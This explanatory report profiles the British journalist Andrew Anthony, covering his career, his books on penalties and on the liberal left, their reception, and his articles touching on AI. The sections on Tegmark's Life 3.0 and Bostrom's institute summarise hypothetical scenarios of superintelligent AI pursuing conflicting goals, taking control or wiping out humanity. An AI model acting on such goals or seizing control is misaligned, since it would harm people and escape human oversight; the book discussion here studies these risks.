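# Andrew Anthony, feature writer for The Observer: his career, his books and his writing on AI

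## Who is Andrew Anthony, and what has he written about?

Andrew Anthony is a British journalist who has written for The Guardian and The Observer since the early 1990s. He mostly writes features, which are long articles that explore a person or subject in depth. He has published two books: *On Penalties* (2000), about football, and *The Fallout* (2007), a polemical memoir about the British left. People who follow artificial intelligence are most likely to know him for his 2024 article on the Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks, which could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. It closed in April 2024.

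Anthony is a generalist rather than a technology correspondent. Penguin's short biography of him, *Andrew Anthony*, lists his subjects as politics, crime, sport, literature, television and popular culture, and doesn't mention science or technology. The latest date in it is 2003, so it is weak evidence about his work since then, but his more recent columns cover just as wide a range.

### Early life and first jobs

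Most of the public information about Anthony's life before journalism comes from his memoir, *The Fallout*, and its reviewers. Ahmed (2007), who had written books on moving to Britain, reviewed it for The Independent in *The Fallout, by Andrew Anthony*. He disliked the memoir and called Anthony's views "chilly and cynical", but his objections were political, and he outlined Anthony's life without disputing the memoir's account.

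Anthony grew up on a housing estate in Kentish Town, north London, and went to Haverstock School, where he met boys from the much richer streets of Primrose Hill. After school he worked on building sites, then in the basement of the Harrods department store, making up cardboard boxes. He had thought of university as a place for the middle class, but he later took a degree in politics and history at SOAS, the University of London college that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. He then spent a few months in Nicaragua and found work at an IT magazine when he returned.

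Ahmed gives no dates for any of this, but Anthony (2007) writes in his memoir, *The Fallout*, that he was a few months into his fortieth year in September 2001. Taken literally, that means he was born in 1962, which would put the degree and the Nicaraguan trip in the 1980s and make him about 28 when he began writing for The Guardian.

The job at the IT magazine is the only part of this history that might interest a reader concerned with AI, but Ahmed does not name the magazine or describe the work. Anthony's degree was in politics and history, and nothing in the account suggests that he had technical training or that the job led to a specialism. Ahmed's summary also omits how he got from there to a national newspaper.

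### The Guardian and The Observer

Anthony has written for The Guardian since 1990 and for The Observer since 1993, according to the fullest published biography, which is on the bookseller World of Books' page for *On Penalties*. Penguin's biography also gives 1993 for The Observer but has no date for when he started at The Guardian. The two biographies share whole sentences and seem to be versions of the same publisher's text, so they count as one source.

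According to the author note in the 2008 paperback of *The Fallout*, he had written for The Observer "for ten years", which would mean he started in 1998 rather than 1993, the date given elsewhere. Publishers reuse these notes, so this one may have been written in 2003, when it would have been correct. He may also have written for the paper occasionally from 1993 and regularly only from about 1998. Neither explanation has any direct support.

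On balance 1993 is the better date. It is the more specific of the two, and it fits what happened to the papers: as ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* records, The Observer joined the Guardian Media Group in that same year. A writer who had been contributing to The Guardian since 1990 would have had an obvious way in. (Penguin's biography is not a carefully proofread document, it should be said. It misspells the title of his first book.)

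Readers often confuse The Observer with The Guardian because the two papers had the same owner for so long. Until April 2025, The Observer had little online presence outside The Guardian's website, so an Anthony article that someone remembers reading "in The Guardian" may well have appeared in print in The Observer.

Besides those two papers, the biographies list Vogue and the Telegraph. They also record two award nominations, one in 2000 as Feature Writer of the Year and the other in 2003 as Sports Writer of the Year. Neither Penguin nor World of Books names the body that gave the awards or says he won. Nominations in two such different categories are decent evidence that his range was real and that other journalists, or at least a jury, thought he was good at both.

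### From film reviews to a minicab

A general feature writer's work can include filling in for a specialist. In September 2001, Anthony agreed to cover for a week for Philip French, The Observer's film critic, who had reviewed films for about four decades and was on holiday. By the second day he regretted it. Anthony writes in *The Fallout* that he had sat through two days of back-to-back screenings in Soho basements, including *The Martins* and *The Fast and the Furious*, and had reached the end of *Greenfingers*, a British comedy about prisoners who enter a flower competition. His review the following Sunday called *Greenfingers* "a hackneyed romance that feels about as organic as DDT".

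That screening ended on the afternoon of Tuesday 11 September. Anthony was covering for a colleague that week, in a field that was not his own. When the credits finished, the cinema screen showed live news pictures of the World Trade Center without sound, and for some seconds he took them for a trailer or an advertising stunt. He opened the memoir with this scene.

Anthony has also reported undercover. Ahmed mentions that he once took a job with a London minicab firm without disclosing that he was a journalist, and worked alongside drivers from Iran and Afghanistan, whom he found resentful of Britain. Minicabs are private-hire cars booked in advance, unlike the city's licensed black taxis, and the trade has long employed many recent immigrants. Penguin calls Anthony an "investigative journalist" as well as a feature writer, and assignments like the minicab job would justify that label. He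 also used the episode in his memoir, where Ahmed came across it.

### *On Penalties*

Anthony's first book, *On Penalties*, is about the penalty kick in football, and above all the penalty shoot-out, which settles a knockout match that is still level after extra time. The teams take five alternating kicks each from twelve yards out, with only the goalkeeper to beat. If the scores are still level, they continue in pairs of kicks until one side scores and the other misses. According to Awesome Books' listing, *On Penalties (Yellow Jersey Shorts)*, the book came out on 25 May 2000, a little over two weeks before that summer's European Championship, as a 128-page hardback in the Yellow Jersey Shorts series. A paperback followed in May 2001.

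England had become notorious for losing penalty shoot-outs. Penguin's summary of *On Penalties* lists three such defeats in ten years and names the five players who failed to score. Stuart Pearce and Chris Waddle missed against West Germany in the 1990 World Cup semi-final, Gareth Southgate against Germany in the 1996 European Championship semi-final, and Paul Ince and David Batty against Argentina at the 1998 World Cup.

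In the book, Anthony asks whether England can get over their fear of the penalty, drawing on history and on interviews with some of the most successful players and managers in the game. He follows the penalty from its introduction, which the publisher dates to 1890, to the end of the twentieth century, by which time it had grown from a punishment for fouls into the climax of whole tournaments.

Anthony argues, in Penguin's account, that scoring from the spot is a skill, part physical and part psychological, and that English players had failed at the psychological part. He rejects the view, common among commentators, that a shoot-out is a lottery, which would make England's record bad luck and leave players with nothing to fear or practise. The kicker has to deal with the goalkeeper, the expectations of a whole country and himself. The rewards are also lopsided. In the publisher's words, "Score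 and few will remember; miss and no one will forget". One could object that three lost shoot-outs are a very small sample, and that a team with perfectly steady nerves would sometimes lose three, but the publisher's summary does not address this.

The press seems to have liked it. The Evening Standard found it "fearlessly erudite", the New Statesman and the Mirror both praised it as a good read, and The Observer called it a "tour de force of narrative journalism". But the publisher picked these excerpts to sell the book, and The Observer was reviewing one of its own writers, so they show little more than that some reviews were favourable.

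A later and more independent mention comes from the football magazine When Saturday Comes. In *Twelve Yards*, a review of Ben Lyttleton's 2014 book on penalties, O'Brien (2014) remarked that it "covers much the same ground" as Anthony's *On Penalties*, written fourteen years earlier, at roughly twice the length. O'Brien gives no verdict on Anthony's book, but complains that Lyttleton was straining to reach the word count and might have made more impact with a shorter book. Between the two books, Portugal knocked England out on penalties at both the 2004 European Championship and the 2006 World Cup. In the 2004 shootout, the Portuguese goalkeeper Ricardo took off his gloves, saved Darius Vassell's kick and then scored the winner himself.

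Ahmed reports that Anthony came to think of himself as middle-class only after publishing his football book and writing for The Observer. His second book, *The Fallout*, came out seven years after the first and was quite different.

### Reporting Britain to New Zealand

Anthony also writes about Britain for the New Zealand Listener, a current affairs and culture magazine published for more than eighty years. Its author page, *Andrew Anthony*, gives his title as UK correspondent. His pieces there are short opinion columns rather than features, and explain British stories to readers who have not followed them day by day.

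One of them, on the NZ Herald website, deals with Mohamed Al Fayed, the late owner of Harrods and of Fulham football club, whom 37 women had by then accused of rape or abuse. Anthony starts at the Fulham ground, talking to supporters, one of whom told him she was shocked but not really surprised. He then turns to the institutions. Vanity Fair had published allegations in 1995, Al Fayed sued for libel, the parties settled out of court, and almost thirty years went by. Anthony blames the lawyers, publicists and doctors who shielded a wealthy client, and a justice system that is timid towards the rich. He does not mention that he once worked in the Harrods basement, probably before Al Fayed bought the store in 1985.

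Anthony wrote a second column on the NZ Herald site after Justin Welby resigned as Archbishop of Canterbury, following a report on John Smyth, a barrister and lay reader who had savagely beaten more than a hundred boys and young men. Anthony again uses an individual case to raise a constitutional question. The Church of England has 26 bishops and archbishops in the House of Lords and presides over the monarch's coronation. He argues that a secular country will tolerate these privileges as long as the church seems harmless, and that a few more such scandals would exhaust that tolerance.

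*Friends like these* (Anthony, 2025), a column from the issue of 1–7 February 2025, touches on technology only indirectly. It discusses Elon Musk's attacks on British politicians, in particular the charge that Keir Starmer had mishandled the prosecution of gangs who sexually exploited girls in northern English towns. Musk owns an AI company, but the column opens by presenting him as a rich man meddling in another country's politics. Anthony then notes that police and other authorities had been slow to confront the crimes because they were anxious about appearing racist. He had already written at length about his worry over this fear in *The Fallout*.

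### The sale of The Observer

In December 2024 the Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian Media Group, confirmed that it had sold The Observer, the paper where Anthony made his name, to Tortoise Media. The former BBC news director James Harding and the former US ambassador Matthew Barzun launched Tortoise in 2019. Journalists across the Guardian group opposed the deal and went on strike for 48 hours. ABC News reported that Tortoise had promised to meet the key employment terms of any staff, freelancers and contributors who wanted to keep working for the paper.

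*Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that about twenty freelancers on contract had been expected to transfer to Tortoise, but that Tortoise ended the contract of one of the best known, Carole Cadwalladr, before the handover. The Guardian Media Group's last edition of The Observer was due on 20 April 2025. Tortoise published its first edition a week later, two days after The Observer's own website went live.

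It is unclear whether Anthony has written for The Observer under its new owner, Tortoise. His name does not appear in the highlights of the first Tortoise issue listed by Ponsford (2025) in *‘The opposite of what Hitler would do’ on better paper*, but that list covers only four articles from a whole Sunday newspaper, so it is little evidence that he has stopped writing for the paper.

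## What does The Fallout argue, and how did its critics respond?

*The Fallout: How a Guilty Liberal Lost His Innocence*, published by Jonathan Cape, is about the liberal left, by which Anthony means the overlap between liberals and socialists in British politics and journalism. He argues that many people on the liberal left had become so used to blaming the West, especially America, that they made excuses for movements that were far worse. He includes his younger self in this criticism. He had marched against cruise missiles in the 1980s and gone to Nicaragua to support the Sandinistas, the left-wing revolutionaries then in government, and he believes guilt shaped most of his opinions.

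In the foreword to the 2008 paperback, Anthony explains that he wrote about his own life because it helps to show how people on the left learn to notice some injustices and overlook others. The memoir is therefore part of his evidence, so readers who doubt that he was typical have reason to doubt his wider argument too.

### The three parts

The book has three parts of five chapters each. The first part, "Emotions", has chapters called Shock, Shame, Anger, Denial and Guilt. After an opening chapter on 11 September 2001, Anthony goes back to his youth to explain where his politics came from. In *Stuff I've Been Reading*, his column for the American magazine The Believer, the novelist Nick Hornby (2007) mentions Anthony's early childhood in a house with no bath or indoor toilet, and later a great many unreadable Marxist pamphlets. Hornby remembers the same student politics, and writes that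 everyone wanted to smash the state while living on its grants and dole money. In *Not quite there yet*, a review for The Spectator, the former Conservative MP Matthew Parris (2007) thought Anthony was at his sharpest and funniest on the political posturing of 1980s Islington and Hackney. Parris had also never read a better first-hand record of how fashionable teaching in a 1970s comprehensive school could fail a bright boy from a poor home.

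"Reasons" turns from Anthony's life to British society, with chapters on multiculturalism, race and crime, and one called "Islamophobiaphobia". His questions in the foreword include what citizens owe each other when it comes to violent crime, whether an emphasis on cultural identity has cost individuals their liberty, and whether old-fashioned anti-racism has started to harm the people it's meant to help. In *My book upset a few people*, his reply to critics in The Independent, Anthony (2007) adds that he doesn't expect people to develop a sense of shared responsibility by ignoring street crime and waiting for the government to make society fairer.

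The last part, "Conflicts", deals with Iraq, terrorism and free speech. According to Parris, Anthony had come to see global terrorism and fundamentalist Islam as the greatest threat facing the West. Ahmed reports that Anthony compares withdrawing British and American troops from Iraq to pulling the knife out of a stab victim, which will not necessarily stop the bleeding. Ahmed found this analogy especially cold, but it casts the occupying army as the knife, which is hardly praise for the invasion. In the foreword, Anthony says that his defence of Western democracy is "not a charter for foreign invasions".

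Hornby gives the fullest published account of the quotations Anthony uses throughout the book. One writer said that Britain reminded him of the Nazi era. Another found "something rather repugnant" about people who hurried to condemn terrorism. An editorial in Index on Censorship, a magazine devoted to defending free expression, invited readers to applaud the murder of the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh as a "marvellous piece of theatre". A commentator on the Asians whom Idi Amin had expelled from Uganda called Britain, where they took refuge, the most inhospitable country on earth. Hornby points out that Uganda was less hospitable, since it had taken everything they owned and threatened to kill them.

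### "It's terrible, but ..."

In the first chapter, Anthony describes his personal reason for following the news from New York on 11 September. His wife, also a journalist, was there to shadow the Duchess of York, who had an office in the north tower, well above the point of impact. The duchess said the whole party was due to visit it that morning. Anthony soon learned that his wife was safe and spent the following days reading everything he could find about the attacks.

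Anthony kept coming across the formula "It's terrible, but ...". He asks whether the words after "but" were meant to justify the attacks, to make the speaker seem fair-minded, or just to add decoration. He decided that in some articles "It's terrible" was the decorative part.

His first examples come from The Guardian, which he had read since his teens. On 13 September its columnist Seumas Milne wrote that most Americans "simply don't get it", and complained that they showed almost no recognition of why so much of the world hated their country. Anthony reasons from the newspaper's deadlines that Milne must have finished by about seven the previous evening and had probably started by two in the afternoon, nine in the morning in New York. By that reckoning, Milne expected Americans to get over their shock and grief and begin criticising themselves within twenty-four hours. George Galloway,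 then a Labour MP, had predicted in the paper of 12 September that many people would think the United States had swallowed "some of their own medicine".

Anthony then turns to the London Review of Books, which asked 29 writers for responses and printed them in its 4 October issue. He grants that they disagreed, but thinks they leaned towards anti-Americanism overall. The classicist Mary Beard wrote that many people felt, openly or privately, that "the United States had it coming". The Marxist critic Fredric Jameson wrote that, as history, the event had "not yet fully happened", and called the media coverage nauseating.

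Beard's passage supports Anthony better than Jameson's does. She attributes the harshest phrase to other people, but says herself that world bullies will pay the price in the end. Anthony takes Jameson to mean that nobody can acknowledge a crime until they have seen the punishment. A more charitable reading is that nobody can judge an event's historical importance before its consequences are known. Most historians would accept that, and it doesn't deny that thousands of people had died. Anthony's objection to Jameson's priorities is stronger, because in the lines he quotes, Jameson expresses disgust only at the television coverage.

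In Anthony's view, these writers all saw things too simply, as the powerless striking back at the powerful, like Luke Skywalker and Han Solo attacking the Death Star. They did not ask what the attackers would do with power if they got it. He thought that the Taliban's Afghanistan, which sheltered Osama bin Laden, already showed what they would do. He also pointed out that the Nazis, the Bolsheviks and the Maoists all began as weak groups seeking support among the marginalised, while people who should have known better looked away or admired them.

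He took a while to choose a side. He recalls an article he wrote for The Observer that November, in which he criticised both supporters and opponents of the Afghan war for bending events to fit what they already believed. Eventually he concluded that there were forces in the world "far more malign than America". If he had been wrong about America, he reasoned, he might also be wrong that poverty alone caused crime, that Britain was only ever a cause for shame, or that Israel was to blame for most of the trouble in the Middle East.

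It is easy to see why one loss of faith would lead to others. But Anthony needs separate arguments for his domestic claims, because nothing al-Qaeda did in New York is evidence about whether poverty causes crime in London. His change of mind may also have been less sudden than the opening scene suggests. According to Ahmed, Anthony began to doubt multiculturalism well before the attacks, when he read a report on the future of cultural diversity in Britain. Anthony says it took him several years after the attacks to accept that they had changed him.

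### Permissive and authoritarian politics

In the foreword, written in May 2008, Anthony offers a more general theory of how permissive people, who think others should live as they like, came to share political ground with authoritarians. He argues that the "missing link" is relativist multiculturalism, the belief that outsiders have no standing to judge another culture.

Someone who holds that belief will not criticise a minority's customs, but Anthony says that the most religious, separatist and race-conscious members of the group usually decide what those customs are. Anyone in the group who disagrees with them then looks like a traitor, and liberals who have promised not to interfere end up protecting the leaders from the dissenter. He gives the example of Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the Dutch campaigner for women's rights, who lived under threat of death and whom many on the left reviled.

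Anthony's longest example is *Undercover Mosque*, a 2007 Channel 4 documentary that recorded preachers in Birmingham calling for violence against gay people and British soldiers. West Midlands Police tried to prosecute the filmmakers and, when that failed, complained to the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, accusing them of distortion. Ofcom found the programme fair and accurate, and six months later the police apologised. Anthony says much of the left either backed the police or kept quiet.

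The police behaved badly, by Anthony's account, and the Dutch government had stopped paying for Hirsi Ali's protection in the United States, but neither is the liberal left. Anthony adds that many on the left condemned the filmmakers as racists and "Islamophobes", but he names none of them in the foreword, nor any of the people who reviled Hirsi Ali. He is more specific about Salman Rushdie's knighthood, naming the Liberal Democrat peer Shirley Williams among those who regretted the award because it had caused offence abroad.

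### Race and multiculturalism

Ahmed, an immigrant to Britain, ended his review by saying that for people like him multiculturalism "cannot and must not fail". This shows how much immigrants had at stake, but not that the policy was working. Anthony replied in The Independent that an emphasis on group identities can divide a society, citing his "own experience, observation and study". Neither man offered much that a neutral reader could check. They may also have been arguing about different things, since Anthony says he supports cultural diversity and a multiracial society but opposes faith schools, cultural ghettos and the habit of defining people by their ethnicity.

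The quarrel over Anthony's family was more personal. Ahmed reported that Anthony's mother had felt that black people were out of place in England, and that his father had used a racial slur while forbidding his children to use a worse one. Anthony protested that this made his parents look racist, and that Ahmed had left out how his mother's story ended. She had lost her father at seven and left school at fourteen, barely able to read. She died on a cancer ward in south London, full of affection for the black women who were patients with her. Ahmed never calls the parents racist, but omitting that ending gives the reader a different impression of Anthony's mother.

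Anthony also corrected Ahmed's claim that Anthony didn't think Britain had gained from its empire. He replied that historians disagree about the economics, and that his own point was about his grandparents, two of whom had been in the workhouse and the other two of whom had died early in poverty.

The New Statesman made the gravest accusation, when its reviewer wrote that Anthony's discussions of race came close to some of the arguments of the far-right British National Party (BNP). Anthony called this an unforgivable slander. He wrote that race is close to a biological fallacy, that he wanted to see far more people from ethnic minorities in positions of power, and that he had investigated and exposed the BNP. By his account, the reviewer did not identify which passages she meant, and later conceded that the substance of the book "does not of course echo the BNP's racist politics".

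In the foreword, Anthony uses this review to make a broader point about his critics. They told him that the liberal left was open to debate and that nobody got called a racist for dissenting, and then, he says, they called him a racist. The joke is good and in some cases fair, but a critic could consistently believe that the left welcomes debate and that this book is wrong about race.

### How common were these views?

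The commentator Sunny Hundal made a more damaging objection in The Guardian on 3 September 2007. He called Anthony's view reductionist and said few people on the left held the opinions that writers like Anthony attributed to them. He particularly disliked the stereotype of the guilt-ridden liberal, and suggested Anthony had dropped liberal ideals so easily because he had never understood them.

Anthony can show that the opinions existed. Milne, Galloway and Beard put their names to theirs in two of the most respected publications on the British left. But he went looking for striking quotations, and these do not show how many people agreed with them. The closest thing to a sample in the first chapter is the group of 29 contributors to the London Review of Books, and Anthony does not count how many took each position. A survey of Labour members or Guardian readers would have been much better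 evidence of how common the opinions were.

In his defence, Anthony argues that influence matters more than numbers. He admits that few people read the London Review of Books, but says those who do include academics, writers and commentators. He also cites the American linguist and activist Noam Chomsky, who said in October 2001 that the United States was trying to murder three or four million people in Afghanistan. Anthony puts the generally accepted death toll of that campaign at about a thousandth of Chomsky's figure, yet voters in a 2005 global poll by Prospect magazine named Chomsky the world's leading public intellectual. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks such opinions didn't matter, but it doesn't address Hundal's point about how many people held them.

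John Lloyd reviewed the book favourably but gave Hundal some support. In a passage that Penguin reprints on its page for Anthony's book, Lloyd praised the book's "force and passion" but wrote that guilty liberalism was "not a definition of the contemporary left", and he saw it as an obstacle to the left's development.

### Guilt or self-righteousness?

In *The Fall-Out* (2008), a socialist blogger who liked the book doubted that guilt was the right explanation. Guilt makes people anxious and contrite, the blogger argues, and nobody would describe George Galloway that way. The blogger instead blames self-righteousness, which makes it hard to admit a mistake. The quotations in Anthony's first chapter fit this explanation better than his own, because Milne and Galloway sound entirely sure of themselves. Anthony is the one who feels guilty in the chapter. He lists "post-colonial guilt, white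 guilt, middle-class guilt, British guilt" as the feelings that had governed his outlook, and he seems to have assumed that the same feelings led other people to similar opinions. In the foreword, guilt is only one factor, alongside wishful thinking and "sinister fantasy".

The same blogger complained that Anthony defends free speech and democracy but says little about economic inequality, which is also a liberal concern. Anthony replies in the foreword that capitalism and George Bush deserve criticism but that other books contain plenty of it. Hornby was sure that Anthony didn't want an unchecked free market.

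### Had Anthony changed sides?

Several reviewers grouped Anthony with other writers. Prospect's *Christopher Hitchens* pairs *The Fallout* with *What's Left?*, the British journalist Nick Cohen's account of his own disillusionment. It says that both men followed a path Hitchens had already taken, having fallen out with many old comrades over the invasion of Iraq. In a Guardian essay of April 2008, the playwright David Edgar argued that such writers had moved to the right. He called them defectors, named Anthony among them, and traced the type back to the people who lost faith in the Russian Revolution.

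Edgar accused the defectors of giving progressive intellectuals a vocabulary with which "to abandon the poor", according to *Pathologies of Defection* (2008), a blog post that quotes his essay at length. He argued that the great progressive victories came from alliances, however awkward, between such intellectuals and the victims of oppression. In the American civil rights movement, secular Jews from the north, often with communist backgrounds, worked with black Christians from the south. Edgar argued that nobody now thinks that alliance was a mistake, so liberals should not be too quick to reject religious allies today.

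Anthony answered by pointing to Ed Husain, who was also on Edgar's list. Husain had left Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist party that Anthony describes as anti-Semitic and anti-democratic, and now campaigned for democracy and religious tolerance. It is odd to call that a move to the right, so the example weakens Edgar's category, but it does not answer his point about alliances. Anthony could have replied that the black Christians of the south were demanding equal rights, whereas the preachers he objects to want to deny those rights to women and gay people.

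Yasmin Alibhai-Brown, a columnist at The Independent, was suspicious of the whole genre. In *A lecture on post-enlightenment values won't help me*, she mocks the "sorrowful confessions" of men who used to be nice left-wing liberals. Anthony complained that she had called him wretched, a "slash and burn apostate" and a fanatic, without evidence. Only "wretched" clearly refers to him. She uses "slash and burn" for ex-liberals in general, and mentions fanatics when she compares "Anthony and others", who she says bend liberalism to suit themselves, with Muslim fanatics who do the same to Islam.

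Alibhai-Brown also made an argument that Anthony did not address. He had described a conflict between liberal values, such as free expression and the rule of law, and their opposites, such as censorship and mob rule. She replied that nearly everyone accepts some limits on speech, and asked whether that made her a censor. She lived by many liberal principles but distrusted others, and did not want to have to choose a side.

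Anthony did not accept that he had moved right. He ended his article in The Independent by warning that people really do turn to the right when the left shouts down concerns that millions share. *The Fall-Out* has also been described as the work of a committed man of the left who was angry at what others had abandoned.

### Praise, and a mixed verdict from The Spectator

Much of the praise came from people connected to Anthony. Lloyd and the novelist Geoff Dyer praised the book in Anthony's own paper, The Observer. Hornby, who called it "timely, pertinent, and brilliantly argued", disclosed that he had played five-a-side football with him. Alan Johnson, introducing the spring 2008 issue of the journal Democratiya in *Editors Page*, recommended a long review by Simon Cottee as an important contribution to the debate about the crisis of the Western liberal left. Johnson was sympathetic too,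 since he shared Anthony's view that the left was in crisis.

Parris is a more reliable critic, as a conservative with no obvious reason to flatter an Observer journalist. He found the book "clever, engaging and palpably sincere", though he took it for Anthony's first and thought the constant confession grated at times. He expected neoconservatives to cheer it as a defector's story, which he thought a pity because the human story was more interesting. He also thought the argument had a flaw that went "to the heart of the matter", but his explanation is behind The Spectator's paywall. The publisher's page quotes his compliments and omits the objection. The review may also appear under the name "Anthony Cape", apparently a confusion of the author's name with his publisher's, but The Spectator credits it to Parris.

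## What has Anthony written about AI?

Three of Anthony's articles touch on AI, though in one of them it is only part of the subject:

- 2017: an interview with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about his book *Life 3.0*, under the headline "Machines taking control doesn't have to be a bad thing".
- 5 August 2018: an interview in The Observer with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, under the headline "The idea of free information is extremely dangerous".
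- 28 April 2024: a feature in The Observer, "'Eugenics on steroids': the toxic and contested legacy of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute".

All three headlines contain quotations, so none of them shows what Anthony thinks. In the third, the words "toxic and contested" are outside the quotation marks, but sub-editors, not reporters, usually write newspaper headlines. Tim Adams, not Anthony, wrote The Observer's 2016 interview with the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom.

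The Harari interview came out three and a half weeks before his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which covers AI among many other present-day problems. Harari discusses how AI, together with automation and biotechnology, might transform work and undermine traditional ideas of freedom and equality. He already knew Tegmark's argument from reviewing *Life 3.0* for The Guardian in September 2017.

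### Tegmark and *Life 3.0*

Tegmark spent about 25 years on cosmology before he turned to machine learning. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology. It is separate from Bostrom's similarly named institute, but was one of that institute's largest research funders. Elon Musk gave money to both.

*Life 3.0*, published on 29 August 2017 according to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*, is named after the third of Tegmark's three stages of life. In Life 1.0, evolution determines both an organism's body (its hardware) and its behaviour (its software). Humans are Life 2.0, because evolution still designs their hardware but they write much of their own software by learning. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both, and Tegmark's main candidate for it is advanced AI.

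Tegmark thinks such an AI would be dangerous because of its competence, even if it were not malicious. He had explained why two years earlier, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Few people would stamp on an ant for fun, he says, but if you were in charge of a hydroelectric project and found an anthill in the area to be flooded, you would probably flood it anyway. "It's not that you hate ants," he says, but your goals differ from theirs and you are far more powerful. Tegmark wants people to design AI so that humans don't end up in the ants' position.

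In his view, an obedient machine would not solve the problem, because it might do exactly what its owners said rather than what they meant. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. This comparison works less well for a machine that understands what people mean by their instructions. But such a machine could still pursue something other than what people want, so Tegmark's comparison with ants applies even without the Midas one.

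The argument needs only an AI that is much more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. The AI need not have feelings or hate anyone. In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review of the book, Rose (2017) notes that Tegmark asks readers to put their *Terminator* fantasies aside. Tegmark also worries about the people who own AI. He told *Scientific American* that whoever first developed superhuman AI could quickly become the richest person in the world and gain huge power over humanity's future without a single vote.

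The book describes twelve possible futures, and machines are in charge in several of them. In one, a benevolent dictator runs society but restricts people's freedom. In another, a "protector god" steps in only to prevent disasters. In a third, the machines decide that humans are a threat or a nuisance and wipe them out. So the headline on Anthony's interview, that machines taking control "doesn't have to be a bad thing", fairly states one idea in the book, but it doesn't indicate how likely the good futures are.

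In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review in New Left Review, Impett likens Tegmark's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however slim the chance. Anyone who accepts such reasoning can be talked into almost anything by a large enough prize or threat. But the objection only works if the chance is tiny, and by Impett's own account Tegmark treats the rise of AI as a "non-negligible possibility". In an otherwise positive review, Publishers Weekly raised the more awkward problem that Tegmark calls for research on controlling superintelligent machines while admitting that control may be almost impossible.

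Tegmark's later position, that nobody should build superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it, looks like an answer to that. On Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, he argued for halting AI development, and in 2025 he warned on CNN that superintelligence could make everybody "economically obsolete". He still advocated a halt to the development of superintelligence in 2026, when Bloomberg featured him in its coverage of a petition for a ban, whose signatories included Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthony's headline alone would now give a reader the wrong idea of what Tegmark wants.

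### The work of the Future of Humanity Institute

The fullest account of Bostrom's institute, generally known as FHI, is a chapter of Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Ough, a journalist who first visited in the mid-2010s, plainly admired the institute, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his website. But Ough interviewed critics as well as friends, and he describes a good deal of bad management.

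The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that paid for a few researchers for three years. At first they mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, then gradually turned to existential risks. Bostrom's 2002 definition of these risks includes extinction and might also include a permanent worldwide tyranny.

Bostrom began writing a book on catastrophic risks, but the chapter on AI grew into the whole book. *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and warns that creating it would probably be humanity's last act, for good or ill. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which makes the same point as Tegmark's anthill, is an AI built to make paperclips that improves itself and turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

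The institute also trained people. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI using people's judgements of its answers. Ough writes that this method underlies every major language model. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and later became independent.

Two movements, effective altruism and longtermism, grew up around it. Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. One of its founders, the philosopher Toby Ord, was among Bostrom's first recruits. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, who helped him found a charity whose members give away a tenth of their income. At first they concentrated on global poverty. Many effective altruists later took up longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key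 moral priority. That view draws partly on a 2003 paper in which Bostrom argued that the future could hold so many happy lives that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. If so, reducing existential risk looks like one of the best uses of a donation.

### Why it closed

In its closing statement of 16 April 2024, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Ough reports that the university stopped the institute from hiring and froze its fundraising in late 2020, and that an administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and Oxford had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, was also offered money to expand it worldwide, but accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, and the expansion never happened.

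The institute was partly to blame for this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it had set the institute back by about a year.

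Oxford has said very little about the decision. Its statement refers to regular reviews of "the best structures" for research and acknowledges the institute's contribution to the field. Bostrom says the university told him it did not have the capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether an old email of his had anything to do with the decision, and the university said no.

He had reason to ask, because in January 2023 Bostrom had published, with an apology, a message he sent in 1996 to an online group of transhumanists, who hope to radically improve human bodies and minds through technology. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while describing how others would take that sentence. Oxford suspended and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

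The dates partly support Bostrom's account. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came out and nearly two years before Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, had planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. Neither scandal can have started the institute's decline, though both may have made it harder to save. Hostility to longtermism doesn't explain much either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which employed MacAskill in the same faculty, outlived Bostrom's institute. "Administrative headwinds" describes what happened reasonably well, but it leaves out the institute's own part in the quarrel.

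### "Eugenics on steroids"

*Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, an essay by Émile P. Torres published in Truthdig in early 2023, used the phrase in Anthony's headline more than a year before his article. Torres, who was a longtermist until about 2019 and who found the 1996 email, applies the phrase to longtermism as a whole, not to the institute. The essay follows the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in seeing longtermism as a new form of eugenics. Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In California alone, they had some 20,000 people sterilised by force between 1909 and 1979.

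Torres claims that longtermists share the racist and classist attitudes of the old eugenicists, and that powerful governments acting on longtermist ideas would produce much the same world. In the essay, Torres argues only for the first claim and leaves the second to a sequel.

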